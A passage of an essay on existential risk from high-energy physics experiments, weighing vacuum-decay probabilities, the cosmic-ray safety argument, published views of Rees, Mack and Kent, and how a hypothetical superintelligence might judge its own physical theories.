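The same calculation applies to vacuum decay. Replacing one in a billion with e^-1000 leaves the answer at one in a million, because the result depends almost entirely on the chance of a flaw. For a 100 TeV collider, the cosmic-ray argument is a second, independent argument for safety. If it also has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong, the risk falls to about one in a billion, because the collider could cause vacuum decay only if both arguments failed. This reduction does not apply to the 100 AU accelerators.

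According to *Probing the Improbable*, a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. A superintelligence could make calculation errors extremely rare and examine far more models than people can. It would have more trouble establishing the theory by thought alone, because many theories could fit every measurement so far and still make different predictions at 10^12 GeV. *Existential risks from fundamental physics research*, an Effective Altruism Forum article, similarly notes that physicists can usually predict roughly what an experiment will do, but run it partly to find out where their models fail.

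*Euronews* reported a version of this disagreement in 2018 and concluded that studying nature is the only way to measure its risks. Martin Rees, who had helped develop the cosmic-ray argument, cited the uncertainties as a reason for caution. The astrophysicist Katie Mack replied that no known mechanism would let a particle experiment reach the necessary energies. Her reply is a good answer for existing colliders, but it doesn't cover machines built to reach those energies.

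There is also a strong case for relying on theory. Even the natural record depends on it, because the number of head-on cosmic-ray collisions is calculated. Theory also provides the only reason to suspect the converging beams, which would pass a simple comparison of energies. Tegmark and Bostrom's limit needs no theory of how a collision would cause a disaster, but it doesn't cover machines that produce collisions faster than nature does. Requiring a natural test for every machine would therefore permanently rule out some of them.

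*Should We Ban Physics?* considers a temporary ban on any experiment with even a remote possibility of being novel, until a species has made itself more intelligent. That would leave the decision to something like a superintelligence, which would still have to judge how far to trust its own theory. Kent's standard of 10^-15 a year is a billion times stricter than the one-in-a-million figure. No track record could include enough cases to show that theories fail so rarely when extended to new energies. A superintelligence that accepted Kent's standard would have good reason to learn all it could from machines within the natural record before it built one outside it.
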